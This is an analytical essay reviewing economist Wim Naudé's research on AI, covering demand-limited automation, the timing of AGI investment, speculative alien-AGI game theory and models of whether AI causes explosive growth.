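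The column recommends procurement partly because it would make AI development more transparent, but the 2018 paper cites Armstrong and colleagues' finding that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's abilities. Naudé and Dimitri proposed combining public contracts for a friendly AGI with a high tax on an unfriendly one. This makes sense because it rewards safe work and penalises dangerous work, but it again requires telling the two apart. They dismissed a ban on AGI research in one sentence as infeasible, without comparing it with the global tax agreement that their own plan might need.

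By 2021 Naudé was recommending public procurement for a more immediate purpose. The OECD's speaker page, *Wim Naude*, describes research on why "human-centered" AI was spreading slowly and how public purchasing could encourage ethical AI. In the 2018 paper, the state mainly had to restrain a technology that might arrive too fast, but three years later he also wanted the state to help useful AI reach more firms.

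### Automation and missing customers

Naudé began a second line of work on slow adoption with Thomas Gries in 2018. In their first paper, they asked whether aggregate demand, the total spending on goods and services in an economy, matters for the effects of AI. They published further papers in 2020 and 2021 and, in 2022, a journal article on how to model AI in economics.

The usual economic models of automation divide work into tasks. A machine takes over a task when it is cheaper than a person, which reduces the demand for labour in that task. Lower costs then let firms produce more, which creates work in the tasks that people still do. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is larger. These models are mostly about supply and generally assume that somebody will buy whatever the economy can produce. In them, any income that workers lose goes to the owners of the machines, who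 spend or invest it.

Gries and Naudé changed two parts of this. They modelled AI as a supply of abilities that can replace or support human abilities, whereas the usual approach models it as replacing whole tasks. They also dropped the assumption that demand automatically keeps up with output. Suppose that automation moves 100 euros of income from workers, who would have spent 90 of it, to shareholders, who spend 40. Sales fall by 50 euros unless somebody else spends or invests more. Firms that expect weak sales have less reason to expand or to buy AI, so automation can hold back the growth it was supposed to bring. This can happen without mass unemployment if people keep their jobs at lower wages.

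Naudé made the point to a general audience in a newspaper-style column, *AI's current hype and hysteria could set the technology back by decades* (Naudé, 2019). He wrote that slow growth in consumer demand in most Western countries made it unprofitable for most businesses to invest in AI, and that economists almost never considered this limit. This was a useful correction, because anyone who forecasts that AI will make an economy produce far more should explain who will buy the output.

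The importance of the limit depends on what happens to the money that workers lose. A government can tax the gains and redistribute them, a central bank can lower interest rates, and firms can sell abroad. Investment is also spending, so shareholders who put their profits into data centres create work for builders and chip makers. Large technology companies have since invested more heavily in AI than Naudé's picture of cautious firms held back by slow sales would suggest. But they are investing in the hope of future customers, and their spending is not evidence that those customers will have the income to buy.

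### Forecasts of slow change

Naudé published his best-known forecast about AI under two titles. *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake* came out as a discussion paper in 2019, and a journal published the revised version in 2021 as *Artificial intelligence: neither Utopian nor apocalyptic impacts soon*. They are versions of the same work, so they are not separate confirmations of its view.

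The cheesecake example comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, but it might have no motive to, so the future won't necessarily be full of them. The fallacy is to assume that a machine will do something because it can. Yudkowsky used the example to warn that a powerful AGI might have no motive to help people.

Naudé reviewed the economic research on jobs, inequality and AI arms races and concluded that massive job losses were not imminent, and neither was a "Singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and progress accelerates sharply. He argued that AI based on deep learning was expensive and hard for most businesses to adopt, that it created jobs as well as displacing them, and that it might not lead to superintelligence. He also cited Amara's Law, which holds that people tend to overestimate what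 a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run.

The 2019 column gave more detailed evidence. In 2013 researchers had estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs could be automated within ten to twenty years, but six years later unemployment in the United States was at a historic low. In Europe, automation created a net 1.5 million jobs between 1999 and 2010. British labour productivity grew more slowly in the decade after the financial crisis than in any other decade since 1761, so AI was not visibly making the country richer either.

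Besides weak demand, Naudé gave three reasons for the small effect. Most firms lacked the data to train good algorithms or the money to hire analysts. AI research was getting harder, and much of it led to only small improvements in existing products. Carlsberg, for example, was using AI to improve its beer, but "it is still beer". Developers were also concentrating on computer vision for driverless cars instead of on AI for general use. He described machine learning as correlation analysis and thought a "robocalypse" would need a different kind of AI.

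In a 2019 interview, GBSN's *The Economic and Business Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé called AI a "very nice technique" and wanted more firms to use it. When asked which countries outside Europe and North America had impressed him with their AI strategy, he said none had, because a few large firms were driving AI rather than governments. He thought existing law already covered many abuses, such as using AI to rob someone, but that autonomous weapons might require treaties, as nuclear arms had. In the column, he feared that exaggerated hopes and threats would lead to an arms race and stifling regulation, and then to a loss of trust and funding.

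In 2020 Naudé reviewed the use of AI against COVID-19, an early case of exaggerated hope for the technology. He later summed up his conclusion in the Global Labor Organization profile as "no, AI will not save us". In 2021 he, Amy Bray and Celina Lee studied a machine-learning contest in Africa as an example of crowdsourcing, in which an organisation puts a problem to many outsiders at once. Such a contest may help a firm that cannot afford its own analysts get around one of the obstacles he had described in 2019.

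As of 2026, his forecast about jobs looks much better than his account of the technology. Mass unemployment has not arrived. Particular groups could still be seriously harmed, because pay can fall or openings for beginners can shrink while unemployment stays low. His own work with Gries gives a reason to look at wages as well as jobs.

The technical obstacles proved weaker than he expected. A business can now use AI without a large collection of its own data by renting a general model that another company has trained. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people with no technical training began using such models for writing, study and office work. The models have the kind of generality he thought developers were neglecting, and they came from deep learning, which he believed might be running out of easy gains. They now write working software and prove new mathematical theorems, so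 "correlation analysis" no longer usefully describes what they can do.

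## AGI, energy and the limits of growth, 2022 to 2026

Naudé had probably left Cork by February 2023, when a discussion paper listed his affiliations as RWTH Aachen and IZA. His first-person IZA profile lists him as RWTH's Professor of the Economics of Innovation, Trade and Development and head of a research section of the same name. The Economic Research Forum still lists him as a visiting professor there. The title on the IZA profile is probably newer, but it rests on his own account. He is also an adjunct professor at the University of Coimbra in Portugal and a fellow of the African Studies Centre Leiden, though the Centre's page still lists him at Cork. IZA, the Bonn institute, is in liquidation, and the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research now runs its network of economists.

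During these years Naudé changed his mind about economic growth, or at least about its prospects. Early in 2023 he wanted the world economy to keep growing so that it could one day build an AGI. By 2026 he was criticising other economists for not explaining why growth is desirable.

### When to invest in an AGI

The 2018 race model covered how much rival teams would spend but left out time. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, studied how much money and how many years an investor should put into a project that may never succeed. They used real options theory, which puts a value on the option to wait before making an uncertain investment that is hard to reverse.

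Suppose a research programme costs 100 and in a year will prove to be worth either 180 or 60, with equal chances. Starting today brings an expected gain of 20. An investor who waits can go ahead only if the value is 180, which brings an expected gain of 40, less whatever the delay costs. If the two possible values are 220 and 20, starting today still brings 20, but waiting brings 60, again before the cost of delay. Greater uncertainty therefore makes waiting more attractive, and the investor should hold back until the programme looks worth a good deal more than it costs.

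In simple option models, the value of a project drifts up and down in small steps. AI has had sudden advances and "AI winters", periods of disappointment when funding dried up. Gries and Naudé therefore added jumps of random size that arrive at random moments, which mathematicians call a compound Poisson process. As an illustration, a breakthrough might come once every five years on average and add 50 per cent to the project's value, while a backlash might come once every ten years on average and remove 40 per cent. The jumps would then add an average of 6 per cent a year, but about three years in four would have no jump. An investor would need enough money to last through the quiet years and the backlashes.

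In the model, the average size and frequency of the jumps determine the best amount of time and money to spend. Gries and Naudé concluded that this may be too much time and money for most private entrepreneurs. In the book version, *Investing in Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) expected government-funded agencies or a few large corporations to invent an AGI, if anyone ever does.

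The method goes back to 2013, when Naudé and Gries wrote two papers with Natasa Bilkic, one on the decision to invest in a radical innovation and one that treated exporting as a real option. An exporter, like an inventor, often has to spend money before knowing whether anyone will buy. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* cites the innovation paper but not the exporting one. It also cites S.G. Kou's model for pricing financial options when prices jump, and Mariana Mazzucato's work on governments that direct innovation towards chosen goals.

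The leading developers are indeed large corporations, but the model's argument for waiting has held up less well. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, pointed out that standard option theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, whereas the United States and China are speeding up their investment while acknowledging that AGI could be catastrophic. Tan explained this with a preemption game in which each side moves early for fear that the other will, and faster development goes with a greater danger of ruin. An investor with rivals may lose the prize by waiting for better news. Explaining the behaviour of governments and companies seems to require both the rivalry in Naudé's 2018 model and the investment timing in his 2022 model.

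### A singleton and hostile aliens

In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Naudé discussed existential risk, the idea of a "singleton", and the use of *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, as a pattern for designing AI. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which could be a superintelligent machine. Naudé connected the three topics through expected utility, which both economists and AI researchers use. Under this rule, an agent should choose whatever has the best average result, weighted by probability.

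He called the singularity and existential risk from AI science fiction, but still wanted economists to study them. He feared that the subject would otherwise lose credibility through the "Pascalian fanaticism" of longtermism, a school of ethics that gives great weight to the far future. By "Pascalian fanaticism" he meant letting a tiny chance of an enormous outcome override everything else.

Three months later, Naudé (2023) went much further in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that any advanced alien civilisation humanity meets will probably be an AGI, and a dangerous one. He assumed that AI on Earth will learn to improve itself, become superintelligent, turn into a singleton and eventually colonise the galaxy. If Earth is typical, he reasoned, the same has happened elsewhere, perhaps hundreds of millions of years ago.

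He gave two reasons to expect hostility. One is that resources on any planet are finite, so civilisations that expand will outlast those that stay at home. The other is the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu, in which every civilisation hides because it cannot know what the others intend or how quickly their technology will advance. Naudé presented it as a game:

1. Earth chooses whether to broadcast a signal or keep silent.
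2. If aliens hear a signal, they can reply, stay silent or strike.
3. If they strike, Earth loses 1 and the aliens gain something, because they have removed a possible future threat. Every other outcome is worth 0 to both sides.

The aliens therefore strike, and Earth does best to keep silent. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the payoffs, which assume that a friendly exchange is worth nothing and that attacking carries no penalty. If contact brought knowledge that the aliens valued more than safety from Earth, they would reply. They might also hold back if an attack would reveal their position to someone stronger, a risk Naudé mentioned in the text but did not include in the payoffs.

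The existence of aliens, the idea that they are machines, and the path from today's AI to a galactic one are all speculative. Naudé called the paper a thought experiment, warned that people may be projecting their own habits onto machines that would prefer to cooperate or keep apart, and said that his basic hypotheses might be wrong.

He gave firmer advice, which was to accelerate AI, keep the economy growing and do more research into why no aliens have appeared. He described holding back AI and deliberately shrinking the economy as "poor coping strategies". But he cited an estimate that an expanding alien civilisation is about 500 million years away. On that scale it hardly matters whether humanity builds an AGI in 2040 or 2140, though the extra century could matter a great deal for making it safe. In the same paper he stressed that nobody had solved the alignment problem, and he considered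 the possibility that superintelligence destroys every civilisation that invents it. If it does, accelerating AI would bring the disaster forward.

Naudé repeated the case in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, in *Predictors of AI doom may have too little imagination, not too much* (2024), to argue against halting or slowing AI research. He added that a future AGI might be able to bring extinct humans back through simulation.

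Both papers became chapters of *Artificial Intelligence: Economic Perspectives and Models*, which he published with Gries and Dimitri at Cambridge University Press in 2024. According to IZA's publication list, other chapters grew out of the real-options paper, his work with Gries on income distribution and weak demand, and his work with Dimitri on public procurement. The book therefore covers the possibility that AI disappoints because too few people can afford its products, as well as scenarios in which an AI takes over the galaxy.

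### Whether AI will make growth explode

In January 2024, the month of the newspaper column, Naudé published a much more sober study with two economists at Coimbra. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, tested the claim that AI will cause explosive growth, usually defined as world output rising by 30 per cent a year or more. They concentrated on the production of ideas, because an idea, unlike a machine, can serve any number of people at once. The usual equation is

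new ideas = (sL)<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>φ</sup>

Here L is the population, s is the share of it that does research, and A is the stock of existing ideas. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If φ is below 1, it takes more and more researchers to keep the stock of ideas growing at the same rate. Long-run growth then depends on population growth, which is slowing almost everywhere and may turn negative.

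Charles Jones of Stanford had shown how automation might change this. In his version, ideas grow at the rate n/(β − α), where n is population growth, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and α is the share of research tasks that machines do. If n is 1 per cent and β is 0.66, ideas grow by 1.5 per cent a year without automation and by 10 per cent when machines do 56 per cent of the tasks. The growth rate rises without limit as that share approaches 66 per cent.

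Almeida and colleagues objected that such models treat AI as a tool that simply arrives, although AI is itself a product of research. In their main model, A is the stock of ordinary ideas, M is the stock of AI knowledge, and each helps to produce the other:

growth of A = (M R<sub>1</sub>)<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>−β</sup>

growth of M = (A R<sub>2</sub>)<sup>σ</sup> M<sup>−θ</sup>

R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of researchers in the two fields, and β and θ measure how quickly ideas in each become harder to find. If both are positive, the outcome depends on two products. When βθ is larger than λσ, the growing difficulty of research outweighs the help that the fields give each other, and growth settles at a steady rate. When λσ is larger, growth can accelerate without limit. If researchers in both fields increase at the rate n, the steady rate for ordinary ideas works out at

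λ(θ + σ)n / (βθ − λσ)

Almeida and colleagues took some of these parameters from earlier research and assumed the others. Research by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors on the American economy gave β = 3.1, and the same team's work on semiconductors, used as a stand-in for AI, gave θ = 0.4. Almeida and colleagues assumed that λ and σ are both 0.8. With these values, βθ (1.24) is greater than λσ (0.64), so growth does not explode. If the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, ordinary ideas grow by 1.6 per cent a year and AI knowledge by 5.2 per cent.

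Under official American population projections, the steady-state growth rate of ordinary ideas falls from 0.8 per cent to about −0.1 per cent by the end of the century. The negative figure cannot be right, because the right-hand side of each growth equation is a product of positive numbers, so growth can approach zero but never fall below it. Growth is also faster on the way to the steady state than in it. AI knowledge grows rapidly for about ten years and then slows, but at the end of the century it is still growing by 9 per cent a year and ordinary ideas by 2.6 per cent, so these figures put stagnation after 2100.

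The result also depends on the model. In an alternative model, where AI helps researchers use past knowledge, the steady rate starts near 15 per cent and falls to about −3 per cent as population growth declines. Almeida and colleagues concluded that an explosion was not imminent and would need "very specific and perhaps unlikely" parameter values.

The most important of those values is θ. If it is negative, each advance in AI makes the next one easier. When Almeida and colleagues set it at −0.4, growth could explode even if the number of researchers fell by 1 per cent a year. In their equations, AI knowledge growing at a little over 2 per cent a year would be enough to start the explosion. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether AI research resembles the semiconductor industry, and the study offers little evidence that it does.

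The other weak point is the assumption that only people do research. In the main model, ordinary ideas grow 1.6 times as fast as the number of researchers. If artificial researchers let companies increase that number by 20 per cent a year, ideas would grow by 32 per cent a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had argued in 2023 that labour is the one major input an economy cannot increase by reinvesting its output, and that an AI that could replace workers would remove that limit. Almeida and colleagues accepted the logic but set it aside, because an AGI "still only exists in the realms of science fiction".

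That conclusion was easier to defend in January 2024. The study also cited a judgement that no AI had yet made a fundamental mathematical discovery, and inferred that AI was most promising as an assistant to human researchers. AI systems have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. They can now do some of the work that only people do in the model, which weakens the link between ideas and population on which the conclusion rests.

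The whole economy will not necessarily speed up as much. A computer can check a proof within hours, but a new drug or battery has to be physically tested. The study cited research by Barbara Ribeiro and colleagues, who found that digital tools in bioscience laboratories gave scientists more routine work, such as checking data and supervising robots. In theory, faster progress in AI could even slow innovation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI that summarises existing knowledge for people, who then combine it into new ideas. The summaries save effort but may leave out something that later proves valuable. In the model, this loss can outweigh the saving when knowledge is at a middling level. An AI that makes discoveries itself, however, would depend less on what people read.

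The study reached readers outside the field in 2024, when the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced its abstract in a post titled *Is an Economic Growth Explosion Imminent?* Academic interest has been slight. RePEc lists five works that cite *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, and Naudé wrote four of them. *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion*, a post on the OECD's AI site that appears to be his, suggests that economists should instead think of AI as a "homeostatic regulator", something that keeps economic activity steady as a thermostat does a room's temperature.

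### Stagnation, oil and collapse

Naudé already had an explanation for the slowdown in rich economies, the "ossified economy", in which fewer firms start, grow and displace older ones. He introduced the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, asking in its title whether complexity was to blame, and the *Cambridge Journal of Economics* published the main article in 2022. That year he and Paula Nagler applied the idea to Germany from 1870 to 2020, extending their work on German innovation.

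AI may not help much in an economy short of new firms, since somebody still has to turn AI's discoveries into products. The growth study adds that AI may favour firms already ahead, but it also reports more hopeful findings. Leonardo Klüppel and Anne Marie Knott found no sign that American firms were running out of ideas, and suspected that the firms were organising their research badly. Better management could fix that, and perhaps AI could too.

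From 2023 Naudé added energy as a physical limit on growth. In his 2025 IZA profile, he described his central concern as the "unsustainable nature of the growth-based economic system", which he saw in a "Guns, Oil and Oligarch" nexus. He connected this to AI in *What They Don't Teach You about Artificial Intelligence at Business School*, a 2024 paper subtitled "Stagnation, Oil, and War". Its sources include research on whether scientific papers are becoming less original, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, and a comparison of the energy return on different fuels, which is the energy a fuel yields for each unit of energy used to obtain it. At a return of 20 to 1, 95 per cent of the energy is left for the rest of the economy, and at 5 to 1 only 80 per cent. A society that has to use poorer sources can therefore produce more energy and still have less left for data centres and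 other uses.

Naudé's two books on this theme are *Economic Growth and Societal Collapse* (2023) and *The Economic Decline of the West* (2025). The first dismisses as "fairy tales" both "green growth", in which output rises while environmental damage falls, and "degrowth", a planned reduction in output. One of his 2023 discussion papers had "the inevitability of societal collapse" in its subtitle, only months after the paper on aliens had recommended continued growth. The two positions are compatible, since a person can think that humanity needs growth but won't get it. But the earlier paper described growth as a policy that governments could choose, and it gave no hint that collapse was coming.

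His work with Gries is less fatalistic. *Economics for a Safe Operating Space* (2025) is subtitled "A Green-Growth-Degrowth Model", so it combines the two approaches he had rejected separately.

The economists he opposes think invention can loosen physical limits. Ideas can combine in endless ways, and people can use the same energy and materials to make things they value more. Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and co-authors argued in 2012 that carbon taxes and research subsidies can steer inventors towards clean technology. If clean inputs are a good enough substitute for dirty ones, the economy can keep growing without an environmental disaster.

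Naudé answered them in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth* (February 2026), a paper on the work of Aghion, Peter Howitt and Joel Mokyr, who won the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. He credited the laureates with showing that growth owes much to scientific knowledge, that it lasts only under very special conditions, and that "creative destruction", in which new firms and products replace old ones, can destroy more than it creates. But he objected that their case for steering technology assumes that any resource can replace any other, and he called their neglect of energy "a glaring gap". He wanted economics to become part of Earth systems science and to value the living world as a whole, of which people are only one part. By IZA's count, he has published six discussion papers since September 2025, including this one.

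The reply is partly fair, since no invention lets an economy run without energy. But his opponents only need clean sources to replace fossil fuels at a tolerable cost, not every resource to be replaceable. Whether clean sources can do so depends on engineering and prices, and a general appeal to physical limits can't settle it. A limit on energy also doesn't determine how much value people can get from each unit of it.

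Naudé also complained that the laureates avoid explaining why sustained growth is desirable. Three years earlier, arguing against degrowth in the paper on aliens, he had quoted Mokyr's answer that "the risks of stasis are far more troubling" than those of growth.
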